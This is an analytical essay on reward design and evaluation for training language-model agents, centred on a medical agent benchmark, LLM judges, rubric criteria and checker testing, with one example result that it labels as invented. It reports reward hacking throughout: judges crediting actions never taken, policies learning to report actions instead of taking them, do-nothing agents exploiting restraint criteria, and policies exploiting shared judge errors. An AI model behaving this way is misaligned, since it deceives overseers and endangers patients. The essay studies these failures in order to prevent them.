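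reward = 0 if any safety-critical criterion fails; otherwise (criteria met) / (all criteria)

Suppose a task has 11 criteria and the agent meets 10. If the missed criterion concerns documentation, the agent earns 10/11, or 0.91. If it is safety-critical, the agent earns 0, less than an agent that met only the safety-critical criteria. Corecraft's formula has no such safety gate and would give 0.91 in both cases. Dent added the gate because good work elsewhere can't make up for a lethal error. The benchmark's pass rate is stricter, since a task passes only if the agent meets every criterion.

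Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8% of attempts and failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5%. GPT-5.4 passed 12.6% and failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 34.0%. On multi-step workflows, the tasks closest to real emergency care, Opus 4.6 passed 1.0% of attempts and GPT-5.4 passed 0%. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents up to GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 on other healthcare tasks, reports steady improvement across model generations, so these pass rates are a poor guide to current models.

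### Checking the judge against the log

Dent rewrote 44 of the judge's criteria as rules over the audit log and applied them to saved runs, which gave 264 verdicts to compare. The rules and the judge agreed on 76.1% of them. In 46 of the 63 disagreements (73%), the judge credited an action although the log contained no successful call of that kind. Five of the six disagreements on safety-critical criteria were of this type.

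The published figures allow a more useful calculation. The judge marked 79.5% of the criteria as met, and Cohen's kappa between judge and rules was 0.402. Together with the agreement rate, these numbers fix all four possible combinations of verdicts:

| | Rule: met | Rule: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 162 | 48 |
| Judge: not met | 15 | 39 |

If the rules are right, the judge accepted 48 of the 87 failures, a false acceptance rate of 55%, and rejected 15 of the 177 successes, or 8%. Its Youden index on these criteria was therefore only about 0.36, much worse than you would expect from 76.1% agreement.

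The rules are an imperfect standard, however. A program sorted the disagreements, and it counted one as the judge's error when the judge had given credit but the log held no matching call. If a rule searched for the wrong kind of call and the program missed this, the rule's error would be counted as the judge's. One rule was also too lenient. A bug in the simulator made every order for blood products fail, so Dent let the rule accept a failed order as an attempt. The rule then credited an agent whose orders had failed because the agent kept leaving out a required field, so Dent narrowed the rule to failures caused by the simulator.

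Still, evidence from another field makes the main finding plausible. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of scorer with human verdicts on 120 desktop software tasks. The programmed checks agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while the judge agreed with them on 95.

A judge that gives credit for actions that were never taken is more dangerous in training than in a test, because a policy could learn to report an action instead of taking it. Dent recommends replacing the judge with a rule in the reward for only 10 of the 44 criteria, those where the judge and the rule agreed on every run. That might protect those ten from a policy that learns to mislead the judge, but it corrects none of the errors that the audit found. For another 26 criteria, Dent wants physicians to decide whether the judge or the rule was right before any rule supplies a reward.

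### Repairs that changed the scores

Before publishing these results, Dent found and repaired six bugs in the environment and its checks. Both models' scores moved, in opposite directions:

| | Average reward before | After | Pass rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.730 | 0.634 | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 0.546 | 4.6% | 12.6% |

One bug made the evaluator ignore some qualifying conditions in a criterion. When Dent re-scored the old runs with the repaired evaluator, 602 verdicts changed from met to not met and 9 changed the other way. Faults in the tools held back mainly GPT-5.4. Dent attributes this to GPT-5.4 following the documented parameter names literally, while Claude adapted to the error messages.

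Claude led on both measures before and after the repairs, although Dent describes the outcome as a re-ordering of which model looks stronger. The gap in average reward did shrink, from 0.47 to 0.09. Dent made the repairs together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. A policy trained and tested on the unrepaired version would have had the evaluator's bug in both its reward and its score.

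### The restraint tasks

Most HealthCraft tasks call for action, so Dent added ten in which the right decision is largely to hold back. For example, the agent should not order a head scan for a minor, low-risk head injury or an opioid for ordinary back pain. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each attempted the ten tasks three times, for 60 runs in all. Dent had expected them to meet about 65% of the criteria, but they met 92.9%.

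Dent therefore argues that such easy criteria are acceptable in an evaluation but not in a training reward. A policy trained on them would learn to avoid the excesses that developers have already trained models to avoid, without improving its clinical judgment in general.

The paper's abstract applies the 92.9% to restraint criteria, but the figure covers all 82 criteria on the ten tasks, and some of those require action. The models met 96.2% of the "did not" criteria and 89.9% of the others, which implies 39 "did not" criteria and 43 others. Only nine of the 234 verdicts on restraint were failures, and they seem to have been concentrated in two cases. In one, the agent started insulin in four of six runs for a patient whose acidosis came from alcohol and starvation, which could have lowered the patient's blood sugar dangerously. In the other, it ordered a clot-dissolving drug in two of six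 runs for a patient whose stroke-like symptoms came from low blood sugar.

### False learning, absent learning or inflated scores

If each of eight responses independently has a 92.9% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight meet it in about 55% of groups (0.929⁸). At 96.2%, all eight meet it in 73% of groups. GRPO gets no signal from that criterion in these groups, though other criteria can still separate the responses.

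Averages also obscure which criteria provide the training signal. The insulin criterion, which the models met a third of the time, would distinguish between responses in about 96% of groups. The reward would therefore provide the most training signal where the models still make dangerous mistakes, as a designer would want.

A criterion that gives every response the same score does waste training, because the policy learns nothing from it, and this tends to happen more as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, found that more and more of the original criteria had at some point given full marks to all eight responses. Updating the rubric improved the scripts in all three comparisons. *RuACT* (2026) splits criteria that no longer separate responses into finer ones that do.

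Near-ties in reward may do more harm than exact ties. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) updated their policy without the groups whose rewards varied little. When they put those groups back, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Exactly tied groups have no effect on the update, so the drop presumably came from the near-ties, where dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages.

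A usable test can be a poor reward because a test has to distinguish finished models from one another, while a reward has to distinguish one policy's responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly the same reward to every response the policy is likely to produce. The policy can learn faster from a much less accurate reward model whose rewards vary more across those responses.

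They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. That weakens Dent's evidence, because the 92.9% comes from two frontier models. A smaller policy that orders too many tests would break these criteria more often, so it would have more to learn from them.

False learning would be more serious, but Dent's account of it is not convincing. If a policy already shows restraint, the criterion has no effect, and if one response over-treats the patient, the update rightly discourages that response. The greater danger is that the policy learns to do as little as possible, because an agent that does nothing meets every "did not" criterion.

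The safety gate could make doing nothing attractive. Suppose a task has 11 criteria, four of which forbid an action, and those four include all the safety-critical ones. Doing nothing earns 4/11, or 0.36. An agent that meets every criterion in one attempt out of three, and breaks a safety-critical criterion in the other two, averages 0.33. Without the gate, it would average about 0.94 if it met ten criteria in each failed attempt. HealthCraft's patients also never deteriorate between actions, so an agent that does nothing loses only the points for the criteria it fails.

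Other features of HealthCraft discourage passivity. Many safety-critical criteria require an action, such as a check before a transfer, so an idle agent would earn 0 on those tasks. HealthCraft also does not penalize tool calls, whereas in Murphy and Saenz's simulator each question reduced the agent's reward.

The closest real training result comes from *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026), which studied a benchmark of 600 medical-records tasks in which many patients need no intervention. An agent that quits immediately passes 41.7% of the tasks. Within 200 steps of GRPO training, the policy's success on cases that required action had fallen to 0%. Balancing these cases with those that required no action cut the score for doing nothing to 8.9%. However, doing nothing could earn a full pass on a task in the original benchmark, whereas more than half of the criteria in Dent's restraint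 tasks require action.

Rewarding restraint can also work. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents on criteria for safe behaviour and helpfulness, and a program checked nearly all of them. Although 2,000 of the 2,353 training cases were harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's score on a function-calling benchmark fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%, while its average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. When the same model was trained with a cruder rule, which rewarded refusals of harmful requests and any safe tool use otherwise, it scored slightly higher on function calling, at 80.8%, but its risk score fell only to 24.2%. With GLM-4.7-Flash, however, the cruder rule reduced the function-calling score from 68.4% to 0, while the fuller reward raised it to 71.0%.

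Easy criteria can inflate test scores too, so an evaluation can tolerate them, as Dent claims, only if readers know what an agent would score by doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The inflation is small in HealthCraft because a pass requires meeting every criterion. Adding the ten restraint tasks would raise GPT-5.4's pass rate from 12.6% to about 14.6%.

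Dent is probably right that the score is not ready for training, but the easy restraint criteria are a weaker reason than the judge's false acceptances and the incentives the gate creates, which look more dangerous.

### Experiments that remain open

Dent did not train any policy on HealthCraft, so the claim about training is a prediction. The direct evidence for it is 60 runs on ten tasks, and Dent, the paper's only author, also built the environment.

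Corecraft, the parent environment, does work as a reward. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, rewarding the model for the share of criteria it met. On 150 held-out tasks, where passing required meeting every criterion, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The model also gained 7.4 points on a retail benchmark and 6.8 on a set of long tasks in other software, so it had learned more than Corecraft's criteria. This run had no safety gate, and the paper does not report a separate result for restraint.

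Dent lists three experiments for future work: comparing the hard gate with a softer one, changing the weight of the restraint criteria, and probing for reward hacking. Either gate could perform better. In mathematics, *H²R* (2026) reports 45.65% accuracy when only correct answers could earn credit for their reasoning, 41.30% with a soft gate, and 39.13% with no gate. *CARE* (2026) trains with a veto of the same form as HealthCraft's.

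But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a gate that blocks almost every response leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. HealthCraft's hardest workflows come close to this. On the 21 of 33 that neither model ever passed, the agents typically met about half of the criteria but almost always failed a safety-critical one. A hard gate might therefore work for the easier tasks but stall training on these. Testing that properly would require separate training tasks, and Dent plans a set of about 1,000.

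## How to keep evaluation independent of training

Dent's planned training tasks for HealthCraft would stop a policy from memorising the test, but the same judge would presumably grade both the training tasks and the test tasks. A developer who wants a more independent score has to change other parts of the evaluation too. The table lists seven such changes, roughly from least to most expensive.

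| Change in the evaluation | Overlap it removes | Main cost | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Memorised answers | Collecting fresh questions | Every error and omission of the scorer |
| New criterion types | Practice at the rewarded criteria only | Writing and testing new rules | Qualities that neither set of criteria covers |
| A different checker | Bugs in the first checker | A second program with its own false rejections | Omissions common to both programs |
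| A judge from another model family | One family's preferences | More judge calls | Errors common to many models, and gaps in the rubric |
| Judgement without the rubric | Gaps in the rubric | Verdicts with no stated standard | The judge's own tastes and factual mistakes |
| Expert review | Errors common to language models | Experts' time | Experts' blind spots |
| Outcomes in use | The designers' idea of a good answer | Large, slow trials | Chance, and other causes of the outcome |

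None of these changes can substitute for another. For example, an expert who reviews responses to the training prompts can catch a judge's mistakes but cannot tell whether the policy has memorised the answers.

It matters where new test items come from. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, first by imitation and then with GRPO. On held-out images from the 16 datasets that supplied the training images, GRPO raised the accuracy of four models by 4.1 to 5.9 points. On five other datasets, three of the models gained roughly two points and the fourth lost 0.2. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but part of the larger gain probably comes from learning patterns specific to those 16 datasets.

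Changing a single setting of the scorer can be revealing, and it takes less work than adding new types of criteria, such as the constraints in IFBench. Bansal and colleagues trained one version of their query rewriter on a reward that depended only on the top ten search results. When they looked only at the top three, its queries found the answer 69.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the user's original question. Versions whose reward also included the experts' rubric reached about 73.6% on the same test. Each figure comes from a single run.

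Outcomes in use are the only evidence in the table that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the response. For the woman who asks to renew her lisinopril, the outcome might be her kidney function a week later. But many things affect a patient's kidneys, so a developer would need a randomised comparison. If one assistant's advice led to kidney injury in 4% of such patients and another's in 3%, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The advice would also have to be safe before patients received it, so this evidence can only come last.

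### Three attempts to separate the judges

Zhang and colleagues built their evaluation to avoid circularity. A third of their reward came from the medical model MedGemma-4B, which answered five yes-or-no questions about the policy's reasoning, including whether the image supported the findings mentioned in the reasoning. Reasoning that led to a wrong answer earned nothing.

The evaluation used three general-purpose models instead. Each received the question, the options and the policy's reasoning, but not the image or the policy's answer, and inferred which option the reasoning supported. A filter had removed any statement of the final choice from the reasoning. The reasoning counted as consistent if the majority's inference matched the policy's answer. For the smallest model, consistency was 94.4% after imitation, 93.7% after GRPO with a reward only for correct answers, and 97.3% after GRPO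 with the full reward.

Hiding the image prevents the judges from solving the question themselves and makes the test quite different from the reward. However, it also prevents them from noticing an invented finding that supports the answer. In a second test, the panel saw the image and did look for invented findings, but it applied the reward's five criteria in nearly the same words. The paper's claim that the measurement "is not circular" is therefore right about the judge model but too strong about the criteria. Two of the three judges also came from the same model families as the policies they graded. This probably matters little for the gain, because each policy belonged to the same family before and after training.

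Bansal and colleagues went further by using the rubric to grade the rewritten query, while the two evaluation judges graded an answer that a frozen model wrote from the search results. These judges had a reference answer but no rubric. A query that scored well on the rubric could therefore raise their ratings only if it also found better passages. Adding the rubric to the reward raised average answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.743 to about 0.755 with three passages and from 0.753 to about 0.760 with ten.

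These gains are small, and the baseline is a policy trained on search results alone. Bansal and colleagues do not report the judges' ratings for an untrained model, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether training improved the answers overall. They also do not name the judge that supplied the reward. One of the two evaluation judges gave higher ratings, averaging about 0.85 against the other's 0.64. This difference accounts for most of the steady disagreement that Bansal and colleagues treat as a sign that the judges score independently. The disagreement is about 0.12 on the same scale and is measured as half the gap between the two ratings, so the difference in averages contributes about 0.106.

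In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with much less separation between training and evaluation. They changed how rubric points add up, so that a criterion earns less credit when the response fails another criterion that the first depends on. Qwen3-8B supplied the reward, and Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, scored the trained policies with rubrics from the same benchmarks. This is better than using one judge for both jobs, but the two models probably share many errors.

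Lv and colleagues then rescored the policies with each benchmark's own evaluation method. The table gives the new method's lead over simple addition, averaged over two policies:

| Benchmark | Lead under Qwen3-32B | Lead under the benchmark's own scorer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (scored by GPT-4.1) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| WritingBench (scored by its released critic) | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| PLawBench, legal cases (scored by Gemini) | 7.1 | 6.3 |

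The lead shrank by at most about one point, so it does not seem to depend much on Qwen's preferences. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people also preferred the new method in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties, but they judged how well the responses fit the rubric and did not check the medical or legal facts. All of these tests would miss anything that the rubrics omit.

Bansal and colleagues' evaluation has the most independent design of the three because it changes the judges, drops the rubric and grades a later product of the system. Lv and colleagues' main score is the least independent, but their rescoring is the most informative check on the choice of judge because readers can compare the same lead under both judges.

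### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they err on different responses. Suppose that three judges each misjudge 20 of 100 responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10. If all three misjudge the same 20, the majority is wrong on 20, and the panel is no better than one judge. The number of *effective votes* describes the cases in between. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is:

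effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Three judges have three effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and one if their errors are identical.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.6 effective votes.

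The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer without human labels would not know which judge was best.

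Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The models are also no longer the newest. But the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes, when the judges had to pick the better of two responses. Kohli's result also shows why agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are independent. The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' panel all agreed on 85.7% of 1,000 responses. They could have agreed because they were accurate or because they made the same mistakes.

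Training can make common errors much more damaging, because a policy can learn to exploit them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the evaluation judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its ratings. These smaller models supplied the reward, some giving a rating immediately and others reasoning first.

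When the reward judge did not reason, the evaluation exposed the problem because the evaluation judge's ratings eventually fell while the reward kept rising. When the reward judge reasoned first, both the reward and the ratings rose on held-out prompts, but reading the responses showed that the policies had learned a general pattern of unhelpful answers that the evaluation judge rated highly. The same pattern misled GPT-4.1 on a public creative-writing benchmark, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

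Held-out prompts and a judge from another model family both failed here. The reward judges had learned from the evaluation judge's ratings and reasoning, so they were less separate from it than their names suggest. When Liu and colleagues withheld that reasoning, policies trained with the reward judges no longer received such high ratings. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, although it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. Developers should therefore report whether one judge learned from another, as well as which models they used. They should also read some of the highest-scoring responses, which takes little effort and was enough to uncover the problem here.

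### Testing the checker itself

A developer can find many of a checker's errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with many generated inputs. The developer starts with tasks that have known answers and alters responses in controlled ways, so that it is known whether each one is right. The checker under test and a stricter checker both score every response. The developer then inspects the responses that only the checker under test accepts, repairs that checker, and repeats the test with new variations.

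Ray tried this on three deliberately faulty checkers. They accepted 83% of the wrong responses in mathematics, 87% in tool use and 56% in programming, while the stricter versions accepted none. That last result applies only to the generated cases, which reflect the mistakes Ray thought of. The method needs no GPU, so it is much cheaper than a training run.

The test also showed why a low false acceptance rate can mislead. A widely used tool for validating structured data accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it could not parse any of them. For mathematics, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses by Ray's strict standard. A narrower checker accepted none, but it could parse only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. Both accepted all 40 correct responses in this small test, but a narrower checker could reject valid formats in other data. Developers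 should therefore report how many responses a checker can parse along with its error rates.

Generated cases cannot replace a sample of the policy's own responses, because the policy changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, outside reinforcement learning, in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Zhang and colleagues checked MedGemma against human labels and found 96.3% agreement on held-out responses, but those responses came from a policy that had not yet gone through GRPO, so the figure does not establish how well MedGemma judged the final policy.

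Measuring error rates at the start and end of training fills this gap, but people must mark a few hundred responses each time. The early sample can also guide repairs. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those wrong rewards.

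Between the two samples, a developer can plot a stricter score beside the reward. Ray did this with a simple search procedure that learned which kinds of response earn reward. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but the stricter checker accepted 15% of the responses. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the checker accepted 76% of the responses. For agents, the audit of HealthCraft's judge against the log of actions could serve the same purpose.

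If the developer also uses the stricter score to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, that score has influenced the policy. The final test then needs a different scorer, or at least new items.

### A reporting protocol applied to an invented result

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting RLVR results, with six themes. Suppose that a developer announces that training raised a model's score on drug-dose questions from 56% to 71%, and that one checker supplied both the reward and the score. A report under the protocol might contain the following:

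| Theme | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Version, settings and the share of responses it can read; the evaluation scorer separately | One program for both; reads 97% of responses |
| Checker error | Both error rates on the policy's responses at the start and end of training; whether errors follow a pattern; deliberate attempts to mislead any judge | Pharmacists mark 400 responses at each end |
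| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; final and best versions; variation between runs | One run; only the best of 40 saved versions |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines trained on random and format-only rewards; questions newer than the model; results by category | One model; a format-only reward gives 59% |
| Rewards without labels | Accuracy of the reward against correct answers | Does not apply |
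| Data and release | An audit of the answer key; published verdicts and code | 12 of 300 answers out of date |

The pharmacists' marks change the result considerably:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Right responses that the checker rejects | 24 of 240 (10%) | 14 of 280 (5%) |
| Wrong responses that the checker accepts | 8 of 160 (5%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
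| Checker's score | 56% | 71% |

The model improved by 10 points, while its reported score rose by 15. By the earlier formula for splitting a gain, 8.5 points of the reported rise come from real progress, 3 from additional false acceptances, and 3.5 from fewer false rejections. The format-only baseline fits this account because it rose from 56% to 59% without learning anything about doses, as it would if it had only halved the false rejection rate.

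Even the 10-point gain is uncertain, because with separate samples of 400 the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Marking responses to the same questions before and after training would probably narrow that margin. The developer should also check whether the 18 wrong responses that the checker accepts after training share a feature, which further training could reinforce. Some of the gain may also be luck, since the developer reported only the best of 40 versions from one run.

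The protocol deals best with errors in applying a criterion. It has no entry for criteria that both the reward and the evaluation omit, although Gupta and Joshi list separating these two problems as an open question. For a rubric-based result, a developer would need to add ratings made without the rubric. Yang and colleagues add the quality of the tasks and environments to what should be measured, alongside the policy and its feedback. An entry for that quality would have covered the faulty tools in HealthCraft.

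### The objection to full separation

Fully separating evaluation from training takes a lot of work. On the main test, Zhang and colleagues' panel judged more than 260,000 responses from each model, which came to about 1.6 million verdicts per model across three judges and two kinds of evaluation. In the invented dosing study, pharmacists would need 40 hours to mark 800 responses at three minutes each, and they would have to repeat the work for every new policy.

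A more serious difficulty is that an independent scorer may measure something the policy was never trained to do. If a hospital wants exhaustive notes for its doctors, a judge that gives short replies higher scores will mark down a policy that does its job well. Removing the rubric makes this more likely, because the judge then has to use its own standard. A low score from such a judge therefore does not prove that the policy exploited its reward.

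The query rewriting results show how to check whether a mismatch between tests explains a decline. When a system passes ten search results to the next stage, it matters little whether the answer is in the top three, so a decline on the top three could reflect a different goal. But the policy that Bansal and colleagues trained only on search results also did worse on the top ten, where it found the answer 82.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original question. The mismatch between the two tests cannot explain that decline. Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing down the target before training and choosing a second scorer that measures the same target in a different way.

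The second scorer's errors also affect how large a gain it shows. In the dosing example, the training checker had a Youden index of 0.85 before training, so its 15-point rise would imply a real gain of about 18 points if its error rates had stayed fixed. A second scorer with an index of 0.5 should show a rise of only about 9 points, even if the entire gain is real. If its error rates are stable and it shows a rise of 5 points, the real gain is 10 points, which is what the pharmacists found. A developer who compared 15 with 5 directly would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the improvement was false.

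How much effort to spend separating evaluation from training depends on how the scorer can fail. Checkers for numerical answers in mathematics rarely accept wrong responses, so new questions and a small hand-marked sample may be enough. For medical advice, the rubric may omit the most serious errors, so review by experts who don't use the rubric is much more useful than another judge that applies it.
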